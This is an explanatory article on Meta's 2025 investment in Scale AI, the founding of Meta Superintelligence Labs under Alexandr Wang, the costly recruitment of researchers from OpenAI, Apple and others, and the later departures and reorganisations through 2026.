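# Meta's 2025 Scale AI deal and the hiring campaign for Meta Superintelligence Labs

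## From Llama 4 to the Scale AI deal, April to June 2025

In June 2025 Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. On 30 June Meta put all its AI model, product and research teams into a new division under him, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Through the summer it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and several startups, some for hundreds of millions of dollars, according to press reports. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at most or all intellectual tasks, though Meta also used the word as a slogan. Filings and on-the-record statements establish the main events, but much of the detail, especially on pay, comes from unnamed sources in press reports.

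### Meta's AI teams and Scale AI

Before the deal, Meta had two main AI groups. Yann LeCun founded FAIR, its fundamental research lab, in 2013. He doubted that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would ever reach human-level intelligence. The other group, GenAI, built large language models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had spent billions on generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 (Goldman, 2025, *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*).

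The result was Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers. The Llama releases of 2023 and 2024 were a success, and Zuckerberg raised the target for the next one. In January 2025 he told investors that Llama 3 had aimed to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

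The teams working toward this goal were unsettled. Goldman reports that Meta reorganised its generative AI groups several times in two years and lost a string of people, including Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, and Boris Cherny, an engineer who went to the rival lab Anthropic and created its coding tool, Claude Code.

Scale AI sold data labelling, a service all these labs needed. It paid people to write, rank or annotate the examples from which AI models learn. Wang started the company with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the early work as drawing boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs, so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them. General Motors and Toyota were customers. Language models opened a larger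 market, in which Scale's workers helped refine training data and test the finished models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google all bought from it. Scale's ownership mattered to these customers because a supplier in its position learns a good deal about what each competitor is trying to teach its models.

Scale had revenue of roughly $870 million in 2024 and forecast $2 billion for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). It had about 1,500 employees and thousands of contract workers. Meta was already a minor shareholder, and the two companies had worked together on Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for military use.

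### The Llama 4 launch

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions an earlier report that Meta had postponed the launch several times because the models missed the company's benchmark targets. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a fraction of the network. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time.

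The third and largest model, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. It served as a "teacher", a big model whose outputs help to train smaller ones. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), ranked the unfinished model above OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Outsiders could not check this because Meta had not released Behemoth, and it still had not when it bought into Scale two months later. Lockwood's *Llama 4* records that Meta eventually abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

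The most damaging dispute concerned Maverick's rating on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. Once the public version had its own entry, Maverick dropped from 2nd place to 32nd, according to remio, a software vendor whose blog is a weak source for the figure. Meta had disclosed the substitution in that phrase, but the same sentence used the score to support a claim about Maverick's performance for its cost, which readers would naturally take to be about the public version.

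Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice president, attributed the gap between Meta's figures and other people's to "cloud differences", meaning differences between the company's test environment and the public services running the model. These could explain some poor results from outside testers, but not the gap on the leaderboard, because the two entries there were different models.

LeCun went further in January 2026, in an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving Meta. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him more fully, saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This charge is wider than the one about the leaderboard entry, since it covers the published test scores in general, and it comes from Meta's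 own chief AI scientist. But he was not a direct witness, and by his own account had had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama. He was also about to start a company built on the view that such models are a dead end. Meta's own announcement documents the leaderboard substitution, but the evidence for the rest is LeCun's word and the failure of outside testers to match Meta's scores.

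LeCun's account of the consequences is easier to corroborate. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, published around the time of the deal, also reports that Zuckerberg broke up the division's structure after Llama 4 and met the AI team regularly to follow its progress. Zuckerberg later said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4".

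### The call and the memo

That remark comes from the only detailed account of how the deal began, which Zuckerberg and Wang gave in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). Witman (2026) retells it in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. In April 2025, soon after the Llama 4 launch, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembers the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

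Zuckerberg recalled two main pieces of advice. The first was that a lab needs few people and that their average ability, or "talent density", is what counts. The second was that Meta should be willing to start from scratch. He was ready to rebuild the team, but he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

The participants gave this account eighteen months later, on the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, the first of the new division's models that the company called frontier-class. People tend to remember a plan as cleaner than it was when it has just succeeded. The two men also knew each other before the call. A person close to Scale told Newcomer in June 2025 that they had been close for some time. Wang was hardly a disinterested adviser, at least in hindsight, since the memo described a lab that needed a new leader and he became that leader. Still, the advice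 fits what Meta did next, which was to hire a few very expensive people and give them their own lab.

### What Meta bought, and for how much

Bloomberg reported on 8 June that Meta was in talks with Scale and might invest $10 billion. Within three days, the reported figure had risen to about $14 billion for a 49% stake. The companies announced the deal on 12 June.

Meta paid in cash for a 49% stake in Scale. A Scale spokesperson confirmed the stake's size and that it carried no voting power, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Most such investments leave the money in the startup to spend, but much of this money was paid out. Scale would distribute the proceeds to its shareholders and to employees with vested equity (shares they already owned outright), who would all keep their holdings, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised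 Scale. People familiar with the terms described the payment as a dividend. Accel, an early backer, was reportedly due $2.5 billion of it, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *New details emerge on Meta's $14.3B deal for Scale* (2025). Scale also said it would use the investment to speed up its own work, but how much it kept for that is not public.

Wang left for Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that only a small number of Scale's 1,500 employees would follow Wang. The companies also agreed to expand Scale's data work for Meta.

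A person familiar with the deal told Newcomer that Meta would transfer the voting rights of its 49% stake to Wang, who had not previously had voting control of Scale. If so, Meta itself had no votes, as both companies said, but one of its executives had many. No public document confirms the arrangement.

A price of $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale implies a valuation of about $29.2 billion (14.3 / 0.49), which matches the "over $29 billion" that Scale announced. This was roughly double its May 2024 valuation and about 33 times its 2024 revenue.

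Reports of the price range from $14.3 billion to about $15 billion. The lower figure first came from two Reuters sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025). Wilson Sonsini gives $14.35 billion, the most exact figure on record. Axios reported "around $15 billion" from its own sources. That figure appears to be rounded, because exactly $15 billion would imply a valuation of $30.6 billion.

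Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, records $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as an equity investment in Scale, so that figure is only part of the price. If the law firm's figure of $14.35 billion is the total, the remaining $0.56 billion or so must be recorded elsewhere. It may be payments tied to the people who moved, which accountants treat as compensation, but this is a guess. The same report shows that Meta spent $15.2 billion in cash on stakes in private companies in the first half of 2025, up from $7 million a year earlier. That figure is too large for Scale alone, because a separate class of private holdings grew by almost $2 billion in those six months. The best estimate of the price is therefore $14.35 billion, a little under four fifths of Meta's net income for the quarter.

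### Why buy 49% without votes

Lawyers and investors call this kind of deal a reverse acquihire. In an ordinary acquihire, a large company buys a startup mainly to get its staff. In a reverse acquihire, the large company hires the startup's leaders and pays its investors through a licence or a minority stake, and the startup continues under its old name.

Meta had three recent precedents. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and much of his team from the chatbot company Inflection AI, whose investors got an immediate return while a smaller Inflection continued to serve businesses. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and key employees and licensed the company's systems and datasets. Google rehired Noam Shazeer from Character.AI, licensed the startup's technology and paid its investors. Meta's deal differed because it included buying a stake in Scale AI. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta hired Scale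 AI CEO Alexandr Wang*, called it "the world's most expensive acqui-hire".

Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risk of a full acquisition, CNBC reported, as cited by The Decoder. Goldman notes that regulators find it harder to block a deal that is not an acquisition in form. The main US law on advance notice of mergers, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, covers purchases of voting shares, so a non-voting stake can usually close without the waiting period, though regulators can still challenge it. When the Scale deal was announced, Meta was awaiting a ruling in the Federal Trade Commission's case over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, in which the agency sought remedies that included a break-up. That trial had ended on 27 May, sixteen days before the announcement. Meta has not confirmed the motive, but the timing makes it very plausible.

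Keeping Scale formally independent also made commercial sense, because its business depended on selling to Meta's competitors and independence gave it at least a chance of keeping them. Axios reported that Droege told customers Scale remained committed to working with them. Even so, some large customers soon began to leave.

Scale's investors disagreed about what the deal meant for the company. Newcomer reported that Scale had told them Meta would be a rich partner whose sales force would bring in new business, as Microsoft had been for OpenAI. Other investors expected Scale to end up like Inflection. One said, "There's not a future of Scale as Scale," but called the price a great outcome. The dividend suited both groups because it paid them as a sale would have and let them keep their shares in case the optimists were right.

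### The case for Wang and the doubt about him

Few people believed that Meta had spent $14 billion for labelled data alone, which it could already buy from Scale as a customer. The deal also brought in Wang, whom Meta could not get that way. He was 28, well connected in Silicon Valley and Washington, and had spent nine years supplying the companies Meta wanted to catch up with. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* credits him with expertise in training and evaluating models. In 2024 he had argued that further progress would need gains in data, which he knew best, as well as in computing and algorithms.

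But Scale does not build frontier models, the most capable of their time, and Wang had never led the training of one. LeCun, who formally reported to Wang for a while, made this objection most bluntly. He told the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know", but has no experience of research or of "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher". *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (Ngo, 2026) reports the same remarks. LeCun had his own quarrel with Meta by then, so one can make some allowance for his tone.

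His last point matters most because it concerns the job Zuckerberg had in mind. A lab head who has never trained a frontier model can hire people who have, if they are willing to work for him, and Zuckerberg was betting that they would be. On the day of the announcement, Meta's spokesperson promised more news about "the great people joining this team in the coming weeks".

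## The hiring campaign of summer 2025 and what the offers were worth

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He searched AI research papers, drew up a list of the most-cited authors and interviewed candidates, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Bloomberg reported on 10 June 2025 that he wanted to hire about 50 people, was meeting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, and had rearranged desks at headquarters so the new team would sit near him.

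A list of citations can only have been a starting point, because OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing much of what went into their best models, and the people who knew the current methods were not always the ones with famous papers. Zuckerberg spent months asking researchers at Meta, other labs and startups whom to recruit. When he called a candidate, he could settle pay and computing power in one conversation. He told The Information in July that recruits mostly wanted few people reporting to them and as many AI chips as possible.

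### The memo of 30 June

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) to staff on 30 June, in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. MSL included Meta's existing AI teams and a new lab, later known as TBD Lab, to develop the next generation of models. Its stated goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone", Zuckerberg's term for very capable AI that serves each user's own aims. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, called the plan a risky, multibillion-dollar bet.

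Wang took the title of chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor who had earlier run the code-hosting service GitHub for Microsoft, joined as his partner and took charge of AI products and applied research. Fortune described the two as co-leaders, but Zuckerberg was vaguer, writing that Friedman still had to work out his role with a colleague. Friedman already knew Meta's plans from a year on its advisory group.

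The memo also listed eleven researchers, seven of them from OpenAI.

| Recruit | Came from | Work Zuckerberg credited them with |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3, o4-mini |
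| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Gemini pre-training; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Gemini post-training, coding and reasoning |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running trained models); 11 earlier years at Meta |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup | Technical lead for Maya, its voice assistant |

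Eight of the eleven had worked on reasoning models, such as OpenAI's "o" models and Gemini 2.5, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Meta had not released one, so Zuckerberg was hiring to fill that gap as well as for general ability. The credits probably somewhat overstate each person's role, because hundreds of people contribute to a model like GPT-4 and Zuckerberg was presenting his new staff to colleagues who might resent them. Still, the people listed had recent, direct experience of training the models that Meta was trying to match.

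In the memo, Zuckerberg promised Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and said the new lab would work in parallel, aiming "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". He also said he would ask some existing Meta staff to join the lab.

He left out three other recruits from OpenAI: Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. They had moved together from Google DeepMind months before to set up OpenAI's office in Zurich. The Wall Street Journal had reported their departure for Meta a few days before the memo. Including them, Meta had hired at least ten OpenAI researchers by the end of June. Another, Yuanzhi Li, followed on 7 July.

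### Safe Superintelligence

Meta had first tried to buy at least one whole lab. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. Investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta tried to buy SSI earlier that year, and that Sutskever refused to sell and then turned down a job offer. The report, which OODA Loop reproduced, also said that Zuckerberg began negotiating with Gross, SSI's chief executive, soon after those talks ended.

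Sutskever confirmed part of this on 3 July in a message to his team and investors, which SSI posted under *Updates* (2025). He wrote that Gross's time there had been "winding down" and had ended on 29 June. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. Without naming Meta, Sutskever acknowledged rumours that companies wanted to buy SSI, and said he was "flattered by their attention" but wanted to see the work through. The technical team had always reported to Sutskever and still did, so SSI lost a manager and fundraiser more than a research leader.

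Gross does not appear in Zuckerberg's memo, although he had left SSI the day before. Gurman and Wagner (2025) had already named him and Friedman among those heading to Wang's group. The two men also ran an investment fund, NFDG, and Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025) reported that Meta was expected to take a stake in it. The fund's investments included Perplexity, Character.AI and the computing company CoreWeave. It had also invested in SSI as part of a $1 billion round in 2024. Meta may therefore have gained a small indirect interest in SSI, which had just refused its acquisition offer, but it is not public whether the fund's SSI shares were part of the arrangement.

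SSI has stayed independent and has had no trouble raising money. It still had no product in July 2026, when Nvidia took a substantial stake. SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and suggested that a first product might be close. Sutskever's refusal has caused his investors no measurable loss so far, but what Meta missed can't be judged without a model from SSI.

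### Altman's claim about signing bonuses

The campaign's best-known figure, $100 million, came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. On 17 June 2025 he said on the podcast Uncapped that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp [compensation] per year". He added that "at least so far, none of our best people" had accepted, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers*.

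Altman's second statement soon looked doubtful. The Zurich three agreed within about a week to leave, and on Friday 27 June, ten days after the podcast, Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren signed with Meta. Fortune (2025) concluded that Altman appeared to be at least partly wrong. Yu and Zhao had led teams at OpenAI, and Bi and Ren had run work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, so it would be odd to call their departure a minor loss. Altman can still be defended on the words "so far", or on the word "best", since OpenAI has never published a ranking of its staff.

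Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff that Meta's hiring felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", Fortune (2025) reported. Altman's message to employees, which Wired published at the start of July, was calmer. He conceded that Meta had hired a few great people but said it had missed its first choices and gone a long way down its list. He predicted that missionaries would beat mercenaries and that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems. The message conceded more than his podcast remark about "none of our best people", but on the podcast he was speaking to the public, and in July he was trying to stop more of his researchers from leaving.

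Meta disputed the size and form of the offers. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees in a meeting reported by The Verge that Altman was being dishonest in suggesting that such offers went to everyone. He said they were for a small number of senior roles and consisted of several kinds of pay, not a single sign-on payment. He also told CNBC that OpenAI was making counteroffers. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Wired that people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages. Beyer, one of the Zurich recruits, wrote on X that the three were joining Meta but had not received $100 million to sign, and he called that claim "fake news".

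All of these people had something to gain. Altman wanted his remaining staff to see Meta's recruits as people who had left for money. Bosworth had to reassure thousands of Meta engineers whose pay was far below these sums. Beyer's denial is the most direct evidence, since he knew his own contract, but it covers only three people and the signing bonus, not the value of the whole package.

### How the packages worked

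Much of the disagreement over the offers comes from treating a signing bonus and a share package as the same thing. An employer pays a signing bonus when the employee starts or soon after, though the contract may require the employee to return some of it if they leave early. Most of a senior researcher's pay at a company like Meta comes as shares that vest, meaning the researcher gains ownership of them in stages.

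A researcher offered $100 million in Meta shares that vest evenly over four years would receive $25 million a year. If she left after one year, she would keep $25 million and forfeit $75 million, whereas a $100 million signing bonus would be hers from the start, apart from any part she had to repay. The value of the shares could also change, because the company usually fixes the number of shares when it makes the grant. If Meta's share price then fell by 20%, each year's portion would be worth $20 million, and if the price rose, she would get more than $100 million in total.

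At $25 million a year, the hypothetical researcher would still earn about 22 times the average pay at OpenAI, which Entrepreneur puts at $1.13 million, citing the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi. Some of the premium may only replace what a recruit gives up, because people who leave OpenAI lose any equity that hasn't vested.

Taken literally, Altman's description implies far more than this, since a $100 million bonus plus over $100 million a year comes to more than $500 million after four years. Fortune reported in July that offers to elite researchers were worth over $300 million across four years, or about $75 million a year if paid evenly. But Wired reported that some offers of this size would pay more than $100 million in the first year, with part of the stock vesting immediately. On that schedule, a researcher who left after a year would keep at least $100 million and forfeit up to $200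 million.

People could easily describe an offer built this way as a "$100 million signing bonus", even if the contract never used those words. This seems the most likely explanation of how Altman and Bosworth could both believe what they were saying. Several separate reports and Bosworth's partial concession indicate that nine-figure packages existed. There is no good evidence that Meta offered $100 million in cash for signing, and even less that it offered this to "a lot of people".

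By August Altman was describing the market differently. Fortune (2025) reported that he told CNBC it was "crazy intense comp for a very small number of people". He said companies were betting that a handful of algorithmic ideas stood between them and superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them. This is the best short argument for the prices. Meta expected to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, so a researcher on $75 million a year cost the equivalent of about 0.1 per cent of that budget. One good idea about how to train a model could save more than that. But the argument holds only if Meta picked the right people and the ideas were in their heads rather than in the habits and tools of the teams they had left.

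### Ruoming Pang and Apple

Apple lost fewer people than OpenAI, but its loss was harder to absorb. Ruoming Pang, who had joined Apple from Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021, managed the team that built its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind Apple's AI features. Bloomberg reported that he was leaving for Meta on an offer worth "tens of millions of dollars per year", in a story that Fortune (2025) carried on 7 July. Bloomberg later gave a total of more than $200 million over several years, a figure The American Bazaar repeats. The two figures are compatible, since $200 million over four years would be $50 million a year.

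Several of Pang's colleagues followed him within weeks. Bloomberg named Tom Gunter, Mark Lee and Bowen Zhang, all from the foundation models team, which had roughly 100 people. Apple put Zhifeng Chen in charge of the team. Apple's models were already behind those of the leading labs, and its executives were considering outside models for Siri before Pang left. But losing the team's manager and some of its senior engineers made it harder for Apple to justify relying on its own models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for Apple's next generation of models.

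Pang also left Meta. OpenAI hired him in February 2026 after he had overseen AI infrastructure at MSL for about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. The American Bazaar, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had pursued him for months.

His case shows that a recruit's earnings can differ greatly from the headline figure. If his shares vested evenly over four years, he would have received about $29 million of the $200 million for his seven months and forfeited about $171 million. The real amounts could be quite different, because neither his vesting schedule nor any signing bonus is public. OpenAI may also have compensated him for what he forfeited. Vesting is meant to encourage employees to stay, but he left within a year despite being one of Meta's most expensive recruits.

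### Thinking Machines Lab

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had spent many years at Facebook. He refused it at first. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares performed exceptionally well. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had started the lab early that year with a group that included many of her old colleagues. The newspaper said Zuckerberg had proposed buying the startup and Murati had declined. Meta then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees, with Tulloch as the main target.

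Stone called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and noted that the value of any package depended on the share price. He had a point, because a total that assumes a steep rise in the share price is a best case, much larger than the value of the grant on the day it is made. If the calculation assumed that the price would double, half of the stock component would be growth that had not happened yet. Stone had also told Wired in July that Meta made offers to only a handful of people at the startup, and that one of these was sizeable but the reported details were wrong. The two sides therefore agree that Meta made at least one very large offer, but disagree about how large it was and how many people received one.

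Nobody at Thinking Machines had accepted an offer from Meta by the end of July, according to Wired. Loyalty to Murati may explain some of this, but the staff also had financial reasons to stay. Investors had just put $2 billion into the startup at a valuation of $12 billion. A founder with a hypothetical 5% stake would have $600 million on paper and could expect more if the company succeeded. To that founder, even several hundred million dollars in Meta shares, spread over years, would be less tempting than it sounds.

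Tulloch changed his mind in October 2025 and joined Meta, citing personal reasons. The terms he accepted are not public, so he may not have received the package he had refused in the summer. He worked in TBD Lab for about eleven months. In September 2026, a person briefed on the matter said that he was leaving and had delayed his exit until Meta launched a new family of open models (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

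Meta hired a second Thinking Machines co-founder, Luke Metz, in the last week of August 2026, about two weeks before the news of Tulloch's departure. He reports to Wang. According to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, he had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in early 2026, so Meta hired him from OpenAI. The headline of MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) is accurate about his past but easy to misread as saying he came straight from the startup.

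## Reorganisations, departures and new models at Meta, July 2025 to December 2026

### The memo of 30 July and open models

On 30 July 2025, a month after he created MSL, Zuckerberg published a short memo on its purpose, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He promised everyone an AI that knows them deeply and helps them with their own goals, and he expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which people would live "on a dole of its output".

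The vision fitted Meta's business of selling advertising in consumer apps. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) described it as an extension of the products Meta had always built to keep people engaged. Zuckerberg set no date for achieving it and no test for judging whether Meta had delivered.

The memo's brief passage on safety mattered more to outside developers. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them, that rival states would probably steal closed models anyway, and that Meta could afford to give models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them.

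*Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) took the new wording as a sign that Meta might release less. Zuckerberg told investors on the day of the memo that his thinking had not particularly changed and that Meta had never released everything. He had some grounds for this, because in April 2024 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities made release irresponsible. But in 2024 he had presented openness mainly as a protection, and now he presented it as a risk to manage. Meta also had a commercial reason to be more careful, since it was about to spend far more on its models and competitors could use any it gave away.

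### Four groups and a smaller division

Five days before the memo, Zuckerberg had named Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI recruits, chief scientist of the new lab. He wrote that Zhao had been its lead scientist "from day one" and that Meta was only formalising the role (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). The Financial Times later reported that, before he got the title, Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta and had signed employment papers with OpenAI. Both accounts can be true, since Meta may have formalised a role Zhao already had in order to keep him.

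In August Wang divided MSL into four groups. TBD Lab, which he led, would train the largest models. FAIR would continue long-term research and pass its ideas to TBD Lab. Friedman would lead products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani, a long-serving Meta executive, would lead infrastructure. Wang dissolved a team called AGI Foundations, which had inherited much of the Llama work. In an email that Business Insider published, he conceded that reorganisations are disruptive but said this one would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Goldman that the team would need time to settle before it could build competitive models.

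The same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in the division after recruiting more than 50 researchers and engineers, and had stopped staff from moving between its teams. Meta called this basic organisational planning. The freeze is probably weak evidence about Zuckerberg's commitment, because he had set out to hire about 50 people and had now done so.

On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, across FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group, but none in TBD Lab. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained, so roughly one in six had lost their jobs. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. He had given Zuckerberg the same advice in April and was now applying it to employees who had joined Meta before him. By April 2026 about 100 people reported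 directly to Wang, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026).

### Who left, and how many

Press coverage in August 2025 described an exodus from the new division. The best-documented departures were a mix of new hires and people who had worked at Meta for a decade.

| Person | Time at Meta | Left or announced departure | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avi Verma | Under a month | August 2025 | OpenAI |
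| Ethan Knight | Under a month | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Rishabh Agarwal | About 5 months | August 2025 | Periodic Labs, a startup |
| Ruoming Pang | About 7 months | February 2026 | OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | About 11 months (second spell) | September 2026 | Not announced at the time |
| Chaya Nayak | Nearly 10 years | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Bert Maher | 12 years | August 2025 | Anthropic |
| Yann LeCun | 12 years | November 2025 | His own company |

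Wired reported the departures of Verma and Knight, who had both worked at OpenAI before. A Meta spokesman told the magazine that it was normal during intense recruiting for some people to decide to stay in their old jobs. Agarwal is a borderline case because he came from Google DeepMind in April 2025, before the campaign began.

If Meta had hired just over 50 people by late August, Verma and Knight were a little under 4% of them. Adding Pang and Tulloch brings the figure to about 8% over fifteen months. Four departures is a minimum, since others may have gone unreported, and Meta also kept hiring. The named departures do not amount to an exodus of recruits. However, Pang and Tulloch had two of the largest reported offers of the campaign, and neither stayed a full year.

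The loss of long-serving staff is harder to measure, because some of them would have left in any year. They also had reasons to leave, since new colleagues were earning many times their pay and, after October, their own teams were the ones losing jobs.

### LeCun's departure

When Meta named Zhao chief scientist, LeCun was already chief scientist of FAIR. Zuckerberg said that LeCun's role was not changing, and LeCun said the same in public. But a person familiar with the matter told Wagner that LeCun now reported to Wang. FAIR had also become one of four groups in a division built to produce language models. In the autumn, The Information reported that Meta had tightened its review of FAIR's papers before publication, and that LeCun had talked of resigning as chief scientist partly because of this.

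LeCun's scientific disagreement with the division predated its management. He holds that text contains too little information about the physical world to teach a machine how the world works, and that a young child takes in far more through sight. He has also argued that language models accumulate mistakes because they build answers one word at a time. If each word has a chance e of sending an answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. For a 1,000-word answer with e at 0.1%, that probability is about 37%.

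This second argument has become much less convincing. It assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them, but reasoning models often detect a mistake and backtrack. The argument about the physical world is stronger, because skill at reasoning in text is little evidence of how well a machine can predict what happens when it pushes a cup off a table.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that learns from video and other sensory data how situations change. His designs predict a compressed description of a future frame rather than every pixel, leaving out details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A machine could use these predictions to compare possible actions before taking one.

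He announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to build these systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He thanked Zuckerberg and other executives for supporting the research and said that Meta would be a partner of the company, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He was more critical in his January interview with the Financial Times, in which he called Wang inexperienced, described the new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" (convinced that language models are enough) and said that staying had become politically difficult.

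Meta said publicly that LeCun's job had not changed and that it still valued his work. This was formally accurate, but LeCun, who thought language models were a dead end, was now working under Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old whose whole task was to build better ones. It is hard to see how the arrangement could have lasted, whatever the two men thought of each other.

### Layoffs and revolt in 2026

Meta extended the reorganisation to the rest of the company in 2026. In May it laid off 10% of its workforce and moved 7,000 employees to new AI projects, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026). IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026) puts the layoffs at 8,000.

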